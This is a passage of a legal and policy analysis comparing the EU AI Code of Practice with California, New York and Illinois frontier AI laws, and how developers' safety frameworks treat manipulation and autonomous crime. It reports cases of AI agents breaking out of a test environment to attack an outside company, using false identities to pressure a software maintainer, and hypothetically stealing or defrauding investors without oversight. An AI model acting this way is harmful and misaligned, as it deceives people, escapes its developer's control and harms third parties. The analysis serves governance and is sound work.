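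It is doubtful that the break-in counts as a critical safety incident. Without an injury or a catastrophic loss, only the category for deceiving the developer could apply. That category has an exception for evaluations designed to elicit this kind of deception, but OpenAI could not rely on it because this evaluation was designed to measure hacking. Breaking out of an environment is not necessarily deceptive, so the category would apply only if the agents had actively misled OpenAI's monitoring and this showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

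The answer would have been much simpler under the June 2024 text of SB 1047. Nobody had asked for an attack on an outside company, and controls had failed, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

The Code covers the break-in more directly. As a signatory, OpenAI has to assess both cyber offence and loss of control, however small the eventual damage. An attack by 700 agents is large-scale on most readings. Even a signatory that doubted the attack was sophisticated would have to consider the agents' escape under loss of control. Other signatories should also take the incident into account when they look for risks.

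### The agent with false identities

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that an AI agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer. Maintainers decide which changes go into a program, so the maintainer of widely used software can decide what runs on millions of computers. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used across Linux systems. Someone using a false name had planted it after other accounts pressured the volunteer maintainer to share control.

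Under the state laws, this kind of pressure does not fit easily into any of the four crimes. Extortion requires a threat, and a dozen invented users complaining about slow updates do not threaten anyone. Theft by false pretence requires the victim to part with property. Agreeing to change a program probably does not meet that requirement, though handing over control of the whole project might. A cyberattack is the best fit, because the false identities were the first stage of one if the agent was trying to get harmful code accepted. It is unclear whether an attack that has only reached the stage of persuasion would count.

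The pressure is not a critical safety incident either, unless it leads to a catastrophe. The relevant category covers deception "against the frontier developer", and the agent deceived the maintainer. An agent that lies only to others may have the same tendency as one that lies to its developer, but only lying to the developer can trigger a report on that ground.

For a signatory to the Code, the same conduct is relevant to several specified systemic risks. Deception is one of the listed ways of losing control of a model, and pressing a maintainer to accept harmful code would be part of a cyber offence. That pressure might also be harmful manipulation if the maintainer counts as a high-stakes decision-maker, although the drafters probably had ministers in mind more than volunteer programmers. If the agent was only trying to get a harmless bug fix accepted, cyber offence would not apply, but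 the signatory would still have evidence of deception and lawlessness to use in assessing the model's other risks.

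## Does the law push a developer towards one framework or several?

A developer bound by both regimes can write one safety framework or several. The Code and the state frontier laws each set out what a framework must contain, but neither prohibits additions, so one document covering every risk on either list would be lawful in both places. The legal texts favour writing about the shared risks only once. They also give a developer some reason, though a weaker one than it first appears, to keep harmful manipulation out of the document that state attorneys general enforce.

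### Who gets to read the framework

Under the state laws, a developer writes its framework for the public and must post it on its website. It may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full text for five years. The laws do not routinely require it to send the full text to the state. New York may change this, because the State Senate's text allows the office that runs the RAISE Act to consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks.

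Under the European Commission's Code, the main reader of the framework is the AI Office, which must get unredacted access within five business days of the company approving it. Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The signatory can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards, without explaining what it left out. It need not publish a summary if all its models qualify as at least as safe as a suitable reference model.

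| | State frontier laws | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Public, apart from redactions | Full text to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary |
| Redactions | Only where necessary, with a description and a justification | None in the AI Office's copy; the public summary can omit sensitive material without explanation |
| Changes | Public within 30 days if material, with a justification | To the AI Office, with a log of what changed and why |
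| Results for each new model | Public summary by the time of release | Detailed report to the AI Office, normally by the time of release; public summary only where necessary |
| Risks from the developer's internal use | Confidential summary to the state, normally every three months | No separate summary |

The Code does not explain when publication is necessary. A signatory might publish its limits on political messaging so that outside researchers can check whether fake accounts are evading them. But it would have good reason to keep secret the exact number of messages that triggers a review, because a propagandist who knew it could stay just below it.

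The Code also requires some content that a company would rather not publish, such as its estimate of when its models will exceed the highest risk tier they have reached. If a developer expected a big jump in hacking ability next spring, rivals and investors would learn a lot about its product plans from that estimate. In a single public document, the developer could probably redact the estimate as a trade secret, but it would have to tell readers what kind of information it had removed. If the estimate appeared only in a European document, the public would not know it existed.

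This is a good reason to have a confidential European annex. It does not require a second framework, since the rest of the text could be the same.

### The cost of breaking a promise

All three state laws penalise a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". They also penalise failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident and making certain misleading statements. The penalty is capped and depends on how severe the violation is.

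| | Maximum penalty | Who brings the case | Is breaching one's own framework enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | Yes |
| New York | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general | Yes |
| Illinois | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general | Yes, once the framework duty starts in 2028 |
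| EU | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Only if the developer has also infringed the AI Act |

The EU figure comes from Article 101 of the AI Act. The Code is voluntary, and its opening objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A signatory that breaks its framework therefore does not automatically break the law, but it weakens its main evidence of compliance. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

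Late amendments to SB 53 cut California's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, while the largest possible EU fine is $300 million.

The comparison depends on how a court counts violations, which the state laws do not explain. If a developer promised to test every major update and skipped the test for 12 updates, an attorney general could allege one broken promise or 12. In New York the maximum penalty would be $1 million for one violation and $34 million for 12, assuming that each skipped test after the first was a "subsequent violation". A court might instead reserve the higher maximum for subsequent violations for a developer that it had already penalised.

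### Would a manipulation chapter become enforceable in the states?

Suppose a developer publishes one document called "Our Frontier AI Framework", with chapters on CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, autonomous crime and harmful manipulation. In the last chapter, the developer promises that no customer can run more than 1,000 political conversations a day without a review. It then quietly exempts a large client. The developer has broken its promise, but it is uncertain whether it has broken state law.

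The laws define a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". On a narrow reading, the promise to limit political conversations falls outside this definition because it manages a different kind of risk, even though it appears in a document titled "framework".

On a broad reading, the framework is the whole document the developer chose to publish under the law. The words "its own" suggest that the state holds the company to whatever it promised. The laws list ten subjects that a framework must describe but do not limit it to those ten. California's attorney general could also cite SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally, which appears in the copy in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

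The narrow reading seems stronger, because courts normally apply a statute's own definition of a term, and all three statutes define this term by catastrophic risk. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the question, and only California's law is in force so far.

The narrow reading protects a developer less when one procedure covers several risks. If the framework promises that a safety committee will approve every release after reviewing all the test results, that review also manages catastrophic risks. A developer that skipped the committee because only the manipulation results looked bad would still have broken the promise. The same is true of promises about security, record-keeping and outside testers, which most developers would want to write once to cover every risk.

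Employee reports add to the uncertainty. California and Illinois protect safety staff who report what they have "reasonable cause to believe" is a violation. An employee who told the attorney general about the exempted client might be protected even if a court later adopted the narrow reading, provided her belief was reasonable. Her belief would probably count as reasonable, since no court has ruled on the question.

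Moving the chapter to another document would not remove the legal risk of breaking its promises. The state laws do not replace other legal duties, so a company that published a false claim about its political safeguards could still face a case under ordinary consumer protection law, whatever the document was called.

The same question arises in the opposite direction for the autonomous crime chapter. Signatories commit to implementing the processes in their framework, including those for risks the Code does not name. If the developer gives the AI Office its combined document, the Office will therefore expect the developer to follow its procedures for preventing theft by agents. A separate American document would avoid that commitment, but the Office could still read it online and ask why the developer's European risk search had found nothing similar.

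### Rules about risk and rules about process

The Code limits what a signatory may do, while the state laws mostly require a developer to follow its own framework. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take steps such as withholding the model, restricting access or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again. The state laws have no matching rule. They require a framework to describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but the developer sets the standard for that decision.

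For example, a developer might find that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, while the filters for such requests are half built. Under the Code, the developer has to wait, or restrict the model, until it can justify the remaining risk to the AI Office. Under state law, the result depends on the wording of the developer's framework. If the framework promises only that senior staff "will consider" the test results, they can release the model after doing so. If it promises that no such model will go on sale without working filters, the release is a violation.

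The state laws therefore give developers a reason to word their commitments cautiously, because a vague promise is hard to break. New York's requirement to describe procedures "in detail" discourages vagueness, but it does not specify how strict the procedures must be.

The Code requires measurable risk tiers, which makes it harder for a developer to be vague. If the developer copies those tiers into its public framework, its precise commitments on CBRN and cyber risks become enforceable in California, New York and eventually Illinois. There is much less doubt that states can enforce these commitments than that they can enforce a manipulation chapter, because CBRN and cyber are both on the state list. A developer worried about state penalties therefore takes a greater risk by publishing its European commitments on CBRN and cyber than by including a manipulation chapter.

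A developer could avoid this by giving the AI Office a strict biology chapter and publishing a looser one at home, but that would be risky. The Office could compare the two and ask which one the company follows. If the public version suggested that the company had no firm rule, or that its models were further from danger than the company had told the Office, an attorney general might call it a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. An exception covers reasonable statements made in good faith, but a company that had written something different for another regulator would find it hard to use.

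State law also lets a developer change its framework, so the promises in it are less rigid than they look. The developer must publish a material change and its justification within 30 days, so it could apparently weaken a rule, release a model the next day and publish the change weeks later. An attorney general might argue that the published version still bound the company until it published a replacement. The laws do not settle this either.

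### No credit for following the Code

Following the Code does not satisfy the state laws. If it did, that would be the strongest reason for a developer to write one European-style framework. The state laws let a developer meet some duties by following other rules, but only federal ones.

California and New York may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer that declares it will follow those rules then counts as complying with the state's reporting duty, but it still has to write and publish a framework. In Illinois, a developer that follows a designated federal standard can count as complying with the whole act, but the standard must also require outside audits like those in the act and address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way.

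The Code could not qualify in any of the three states because it is not federal, however strict it is. Another Illinois bill, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, would treat a developer as meeting one of its requirements if the developer had a similar safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the rules adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. SB 315, which became law, has no such clause.

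The focus on federal rules fits the purpose of these laws, which their supporters see partly as a substitute for action in Washington. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald.

The Code does not give credit for state compliance either, but it is flexible about format. A signatory may refer to information it has already given the AI Office and may provide a model report through a public link. A developer could therefore start from its American documents and add what the Code requires, instead of writing new ones.

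### What auditors in Illinois will check

The annual audits in Illinois begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. Under the act published by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor checks compliance with the framework and transparency rules and does not have to test a model or decide whether it is safe. The description of these as "safety audits of frontier AI models" in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) is therefore misleading.

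Suppose a framework promises an outside biology test before every major release, and the developer made three such releases that year. The auditor would check that all three tests took place, that the developer followed its own rule on the results, and that its public summaries matched those results. The auditor would also assess internal controls, including whether senior staff had real authority to carry out the framework. But a developer with a very lax threshold could pass by following it.

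Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted framework, though the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements and the reason for it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

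With a combined document, the auditor would have to decide whether the audit covered the manipulation chapter. An auditor who read the scope broadly would look for the exempted client, and the finding would appear on the company's website, where the AI Office could read it. That publicity might well worry a developer more than the $1 million penalty.

However, one document would save work. The Code requires a signatory to assess its framework, including any failures to follow it, at least every 12 months, and the state laws require a yearly review. A developer with one set of procedures can use the same records for the audit, the state review and the European assessment.

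### One developer's choice

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue has signed the Code and sells the same models in Europe and the United States. In 2028 it must decide how to organise its commitments. The main case is the political client from earlier, whom the developer allowed to exceed its limit for 50 days.

If the developer puts everything in one public framework and a court adopts the broad reading, the developer could owe up to $1 million in each state, or $3 million in total. If the court treated every day as a separate violation, the maximum would be $50 million in California and $148 million each in New York and Illinois, or $346 million in total. That exceeds the $300 million EU maximum, but a court would be unlikely to impose the top penalty 50 times for one exemption. On the narrow reading, the developer would owe nothing under the three laws.

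Putting the manipulation chapter in a separate European document avoids that risk on either reading, but leaves the developer's exposure in Europe unchanged. The benefit of separation is therefore probably a few million dollars at most, plus some relief from auditors and publicity, and it depends on what seems to be the weaker reading of the law.

Keeping two complete frameworks also creates risks. If the developer replaces its monthly hacking test with a better quarterly one in March but updates only the European document, its staff will break the American document's published promise every month for the rest of the year. Because that promise concerns cyberattacks, the developer could not argue that it fell outside the state definition of a framework, so this violation would be clear, unlike the doubtful one it kept two frameworks to avoid.

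A developer could avoid most of this trouble by writing one public framework, adding a European supplement and sending both to the AI Office. The framework would cover CBRN, cyber, loss of control and autonomous crime, with the general procedures that apply to all of them. The supplement would contain the developer's manipulation tiers, its timeline estimates and any further risks it found in its search. It would open by stating that it is not part of the framework required by state law. That statement could not override a statute, but it would support the narrow reading and make it harder for an attorney general to argue that the company had presented a promise in the supplement as a state commitment.

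The developer might still publish the supplement, because Measure 10.2 may require a public summary and voters have an obvious interest in the supplement. But the law gives the developer little incentive to publish more than that summary. State law doesn't reward a company for explaining its manipulation safeguards in detail, and the explanation makes it easier for critics to prove that the company didn't do what it said.

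### Who can change the lists

The developer also has to plan for changes in the rules, and each list changes through a different process.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* commits the AI Office to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by about the summer of 2027. The Office can issue guidance on the Code's concepts in the meantime. A new version does not automatically bind existing signatories. The Commission will invite them to sign it, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. A company that disliked a new entry could therefore refuse to sign the updated text, but it would still have to show that it complied with the AI Act.

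State officials have less power over the American list of harms. An early version of SB 53 let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by rulemaking, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final act replaced that power with yearly advice from the Department of Technology, and that advice does not cover the list of harms. New York's office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, but it almost certainly could not add manipulation to the statutory definition by rule. The annual incident reports in New York and Illinois may recommend any kind of amendment, but only the legislatures can act on the recommendations. Cities in California and Illinois cannot add their own risks, because both laws reserve this subject to the state.

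Congress could change the US rules much faster. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. If a version of the FRONTIER Act fully preempted the state laws, the duty to publish a framework could end in all three states at once, while the signatory's commitments to the AI Office would continue.

This uncertainty favours a shared core with separable parts. If the Code's next version changed the entry on manipulation, the developer would edit only the supplement. In a single document, that edit might count as a material modification of its state framework, and the developer would then have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. If New York added a fourth harm route, the developer could amend the public core without rewriting its European tiers.

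Putting some commitments in an unpublished supplement may be convenient for the developer but worse for the public. If the company withdrew from the Code and deleted its manipulation commitments from a single public framework, anyone could see the deletion, and on the broad reading the company would have to explain it. If those commitments were in the supplement, the company could drop them without telling anyone except the AI Office.

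## Which list do developers' published frameworks follow?

Developers' published frameworks do not follow either list in full. Google and Anthropic have set exploratory thresholds for harmful manipulation, which only the Code names, but they do not list the crimes that only the state laws name. OpenAI names manipulation and all four crimes in one document but sets no threshold for any of them. The frameworks that Meta and xAI had published by mid-2026 name neither manipulation nor the crimes, and Mistral had not published a framework by then.

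### What each company has published

The table below gives each company one of four values for each risk:

- Threshold defined: the company describes a level of ability at which it would act, even if it calls that level exploratory.
- Assessed without a threshold: the company names the risk and assesses it, but has no level specific to it.
- Mentioned and set aside: the company names the risk but has no working method for assessing it before release.
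- Absent: the company does not name the risk, though one of its broader categories may cover part of it.

The entries for OpenAI and Google come from the companies' own documents. The entries for Meta, xAI and Mistral, and the details of Anthropic's thresholds, come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies' safety practices by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so a newer document could change an entry.

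| Developer | Public documents | Laws the company says they answer | Harmful manipulation | Autonomous criminal conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, with the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy beside it | SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements" | Threshold defined (two exploratory tiers) | Absent |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, with the voluntary Preparedness Framework beside it | SB 53 and the Code | Mentioned and set aside | Assessed without a threshold, under loss of control |
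| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | None | Threshold defined (one exploratory level) | Absent |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework and the older Frontier AI Framework | None reported | Absent | Absent |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | None reported | Absent | Absent |
| Mistral | None | Not applicable | Absent | Absent |

Microsoft and Amazon are not in the table because the Institute did not review them. Both published voluntary frameworks in early 2025, before the Code was final or any of the three state laws had passed, so those frameworks could not show how either company responded to the rules.

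When a published framework leaves out manipulation, that is weaker evidence that the developer has no procedure for it than when the framework leaves out autonomous crime, such as theft. A signatory of the Code could have detailed manipulation tiers in the confidential framework it gives the AI Office. Mistral is the extreme case, because it has signed the Code and is probably outside the state laws, so it may have a long confidential framework or none at all. By contrast, the state laws require a public framework, so a covered company that doesn't mention theft in its framework probably has no separate procedure for it, unless it has redacted one.

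### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google has kept one public framework since May 2024. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was still the latest on Google DeepMind's website in late July.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names no law. It comes closest in a footnote that links to Anthropic's announcement about complying with SB 53. The matching footnote in the September 2025 version had no such link.

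Even so, some of the wording matches the European texts. Google uses the AI Act's phrase "high-impact capabilities", and it looks for risks by considering a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what its tools and setting allow it to do), as the Code asks signatories to do. Google also uses the phrase "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", which appears in OpenAI's compliance document too. Both companies probably took it from the same source, most likely the Code. Google therefore seems to use a single framework for every regime, without saying which promises it makes under which law.

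A model reaches Google's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its interactions with people, and if the extra harm could reasonably be expected to be severe. Google does not quantify any of these terms or list the high-stakes contexts, and the Future of Life Institute notes that Google does not describe severe harm in detail.

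If Google found that a new model moved political opinions by 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 13 points for the models in the Oxford-led experiments, nobody outside the company could tell from the framework whether that model had reached the threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Google measures extra harm against a baseline without generative AI, which makes the threshold easier to reach than a comparison with existing chatbots would. But Google can consider rival models when it decides whether to release its own. If another company's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. The AI Office wants signatories to use this marginal-risk argument only in exceptional cases.

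Google's framework treats manipulation as a form of misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm. The Code's entry on manipulation is not limited to threat actors. If a governing party used a model to mislead voters, Google would first have to decide whether the party was a threat actor.

Google's framework also sets no level below its single threshold for manipulation, although version 3.1 added a lower "tracked" level for CBRN harm that is significant but not severe. Under the framework, a model that has reached no level poses an acceptable risk. A model that could swing a mayoral election but not a national one might therefore trigger no safeguards under it, though Google's other policies could still apply.

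If a model reached the threshold, Google would have to prepare a safety case, an argument that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, before releasing the model widely. It would also protect the model's weights with security meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google recommends the same security level for CBRN and cyber, but it argues against more expensive security for manipulation because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

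Google tests for this risk. When it introduced the threshold, a representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company had developed a new set of evaluations for it. Google DeepMind (2026) later presented its manipulation experiments alongside the threshold. But the framework does not specify what experimental result would mean that a model had reached the threshold, so "threshold defined" is a generous description.

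### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI set thresholds for persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, before any law required them. It dropped the category in the second version, on 15 April 2025. That version tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and it lists long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks for further research.

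An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked to remain anonymous, supported the decision. He told Fortune (2025) that he thought it reasonable to deal with disinformation through the company's terms of service, since persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

The Preparedness Framework also defines severe harm narrowly, as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, according to the Future of Life Institute. A stolen election would not meet that definition unless it led to something like a war or a financial crisis.

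OpenAI added manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. OpenAI designates it as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code. The document does not mention New York or Illinois, whose laws had not yet taken effect. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach.

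OpenAI built its risk list from both the EU and state rules. Its definitions of CBRN risk and cyber offence repeat the Code almost word for word. Its entry on loss of control starts with the Code's idea that people can no longer direct, modify or shut down a model, then adds the states' language about a model evading its developer or user.

OpenAI's manipulation entry is narrower than the Code's. It begins with the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples, but it doesn't mention high-stakes decision-makers, as the Code does. The examples are not exhaustive, so deceiving a defence minister could still count, but the entry gives staff little reason to test for it.

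The larger gap is in the chapter on risk tiers, which sets three tiers each for cyber, CBRN and loss of control but none for manipulation. The manipulation section is one short paragraph, in which OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and warns that "this risk tier" may change substantially. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach for manipulation.

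OpenAI argues that system-level measures such as monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release. This argument has some merit, because an influence campaign depends on fake accounts, voter data and repeated contact, and the developer can see some of that only once a customer starts using the model. Monitoring also avoids having to forecast effects on an election from a laboratory score.

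But monitoring starts after people have access to the model, and a three-month campaign could do most of its damage before anyone linked the accounts behind it. Monitoring also works only where the developer runs the model itself or can see how customers use it. Developers can test before release, as Google has done, and OpenAI itself created the MakeMePay test. Testing and monitoring serve different purposes, and a developer could do both.

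OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out. It can't take the same precaution for manipulation, because it has no threshold for that risk.

The absence of tiers is hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires measurable tiers for all four specified systemic risks. OpenAI's full framework might contain them, in which case the public summary is misleading, because it describes the company's approach to assessing this risk as unfinished. Otherwise, OpenAI will have to persuade the AI Office that monitoring is enough.

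OpenAI includes manipulation in the document it uses for California. This creates very little risk of state enforcement, because the manipulation paragraphs contain almost no promises that the company could break.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic's framework is the clearest case of a company adding manipulation to a compliance document. Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The announcement listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control, but did not mention manipulation. The Future of Life Institute reviewed the March 2026 version, which included harmful manipulation, and marked that risk as new.

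The Code is the most likely reason for the addition, which Anthropic does not explain on its website. The Code required it, unlike the three state laws. Anthropic had also announced, on 21 July 2025 according to the marketing news site PPC Land, that it intended to sign the Code. However, Anthropic describes the document only as its framework for SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements".

The Institute describes two manipulation tiers, both exploratory. The lower tier concerns "campaign infrastructure enablement", which presumably means helping someone build and run the systems behind an influence campaign. At the higher tier, the model adapts its techniques and carries out the campaign autonomously. If a political consultant used the model to create 3,000 fake profiles and a posting schedule, that would probably fall under the lower tier. If the model also ran the profiles for weeks and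 changed its approach whenever voters became suspicious, that would be closer to the higher tier.

Google's threshold depends on how much people change after interacting with a model, while Anthropic's tiers depend on how much of a campaign the model can run. A very persuasive model that kept losing track of its fake identities could reach Google's threshold but not Anthropic's higher tier. A model that ran a huge network competently but convinced hardly anyone could reach Anthropic's higher tier but not Google's threshold. Both companies could comply with the same entry in the Code, but nobody could use their thresholds to compare a Gemini model with a Claude model.

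Anthropic's kind of tier is probably easier to test, because a developer can check whether a model completes each step without recruiting thousands of volunteers. But completing the steps does not show that anyone would believe the result.

Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, could run an influence campaign from beginning to end. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an outside summary of the model's system card (the safety report published with a model), describes two test scenarios. The fully trained model refused both from the start and completed almost none of the tasks.

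A model's refusals are little evidence of what it can do, and someone might trick it into cooperating or steal its weights and remove its safety training. Anthropic therefore also assessed what Mythos Preview could do. It concluded that the model was more capable than its predecessors but still needed substantial human direction for most steps. The model could not by itself manage a network of fake identities, coordinate the delivery of content or deceive people at scale. Independent evaluators reached a similar conclusion.

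That result suggests Mythos Preview was below the higher manipulation tier, since it could not run a campaign alone. It is weaker evidence about the lower tier, because a model that needs close direction may still save a campaign's staff a lot of work. In the earlier example of a campaign reaching ten million voters, a human-led group could have used such a model for some of the work, but it would have needed many people to supervise the accounts.

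Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated AI research, but it does not include manipulation. It also makes recommendations for the whole industry, which would fit awkwardly in a compliance document.

Anthropic explained in December 2025 that its voluntary policy reflects what it believes best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements. OpenAI gives a similar reason for keeping the Preparedness Framework. Both companies therefore present the compliance document as the legal minimum and the voluntary policy as going further. However, each company's compliance document covers manipulation, which its voluntary policy leaves out.

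Each company's two documents also use different scales of harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's voluntary policy reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme dangers, such as threats to human existence, while its compliance framework uses figures close to those in the state laws. This is a good practical reason to keep two documents, since a $2 billion theft would matter under the compliance framework but fall far below the dangers the voluntary policy covers.

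### Where extortion and theft appear

OpenAI is the only developer in the table that names the states' four crimes. Its definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct by a model that "would constitute a crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it. The wording is close to the statutes, but OpenAI uses the word "autonomous" in place of the condition that there be no meaningful human oversight.

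Loss of control is a wider category than its name suggests when it includes the crimes. It can cover even an agent that steals on its user's instructions, as long as the agent acts autonomously.

OpenAI's tiers rise with a model's skill at complex tasks and its ability to deceive and evade monitoring, and most of them remain exploratory. They do not measure the risk of theft directly. The closest they come is an example in the top tier of a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". But theft does not always require great skill. An agent that already controls a company's payments could send $1.1 billion to the wrong account in one transaction, even if it was only as capable as a model in OpenAI's lowest tier. Whether it would do that depends more on its tendencies and permissions than on its ability.

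Google's framework does not mention extortion or theft by a model. The hypothetical $1.2 billion scam, in which an unsupervised agent cheats investors, shows the gap this can leave. Google's misuse categories fit the scam badly because no human meant to defraud anyone. Its misalignment category depends on whether a model has enough stealth and situational awareness to seriously undermine human control, and the agent needed neither because nobody was watching it.

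Anthropic's category of sabotage and loss of control covers the scam better. The Future of Life Institute reports that the category's tiers depend on autonomy, sophistication at deception and the potential for "unsanctioned action". The agent's fraud was unsanctioned, but the category would fit less well if the user had told the agent to cheat investors. Anthropic tests whether its models will engage in fraud, but under its usage policy, which sets the rules for customers.

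Meta's loss-of-control category covers failures of important control mechanisms, so it would probably apply only if an agent had bypassed a safeguard. xAI also has a loss-of-control category, but its threshold for a catastrophe, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, applies only to weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure.

Developers may have put these crimes under other categories because they organise their frameworks around things they can test. A company can set tasks that require skills such as hacking or evading a monitor. The state list describes legal outcomes, and several skills could lead to each one. For example, an agent could commit theft by breaking into a bank, lying to a pension fund or abusing a password its employer gave it.

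The state laws do not require a developer to repeat their wording, so a framework could lawfully deal with theft under another heading, provided that heading covers the same kinds of theft. A company that considers only theft by escaped models leaves out theft by an unsupervised agent that follows its user's instructions. It would have to argue that a billion-dollar theft of that kind was not a foreseeable and material risk.

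Developers might close the gap by searching for further risks. The Institute found that neither of Anthropic's documents specified a way to identify new risk areas before a model's release, and that xAI had no explicit process for finding unknown risks. Google commits to looking for further risk areas but does not explain how.

The figures in these documents also do not quite match the state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both refer to more than 50 fatalities and leave out the serious injuries that the laws also count. They treat the figure as an example rather than a limit, so they could still count an accident that mostly injured people. xAI's figure of 100 deaths is the furthest from the laws, perhaps because its document dates from 20 August 2025, before California enacted the final figure.

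### Does signing the Code explain the difference?

Three of the five signatories in the table publicly name harmful manipulation, while Meta, the only company that refused to sign, does not. This is weak evidence that the Code explains the difference, because the comparison group is one company. xAI and Mistral also signed the Code's safety chapter but have published nothing on manipulation.

The dates are more useful than the count.

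| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI begins tracking persuasion in its voluntary framework |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion |
| July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final Code, which names harmful manipulation |
| August 2025 | xAI publishes a framework that does not name it |
| September 2025 | Google adds an exploratory threshold, a week before California enacts SB 53 |
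| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes its compliance framework without it |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's updated framework includes two exploratory tiers |
| April 2026 | Meta publishes a new framework that does not name it |
| May 2026 | OpenAI names it in a new compliance document, without tiers |

Only OpenAI's original manipulation category predates the Code's first draft. All current public entries on manipulation came after the Code's final text. In a November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found manipulation on Google's list but not on OpenAI's. OpenAI added it only when it wrote a document specifically about its legal duties.

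The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, because it had already considered the risk and decided not to track it. The company probably did not change its mind about the science, since it still prefers monitoring to testing. A new legal duty explains the change much better. Anthropic's addition also fits this explanation.

The Code's influence on Google is harder to judge. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its manipulation threshold about ten weeks after the final Code, and drafts of the Code had included manipulation since November 2024. But Google attributed the change to work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice, not to the law. It also put manipulation in its main framework and has run large experiments on it, which suggests an interest beyond compliance. The Code may have affected when Google added the threshold more than its decision to add one.

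Meta's criteria for selecting risks may also explain why its framework omits manipulation. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta considers only risks that are plausible, catastrophic, "net-new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". By net-new, Meta means an outcome that nobody could achieve as described without general-purpose AI. An influence campaign is unlikely to meet these criteria, because people have misled voters for centuries and the damage builds up over months. Meta might therefore have left manipulation out of its voluntary framework even if it had signed the Code.

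These criteria do not determine Meta's duties in Europe, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk does not require harm to be instantaneous. Meta could meet those duties in a document it gives only to the Commission.

The state laws can't be tested in a similar way, because they cover, or probably cover, every developer in the table that has published a framework. They have had much less visible effect on the headings developers use. The main evidence of an effect is again OpenAI, which added the four crimes in the document it wrote partly for California. Anthropic wrote its compliance framework for the same law, but none of the risk headings it announced is a crime from the statute.

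### What independent reviewers found

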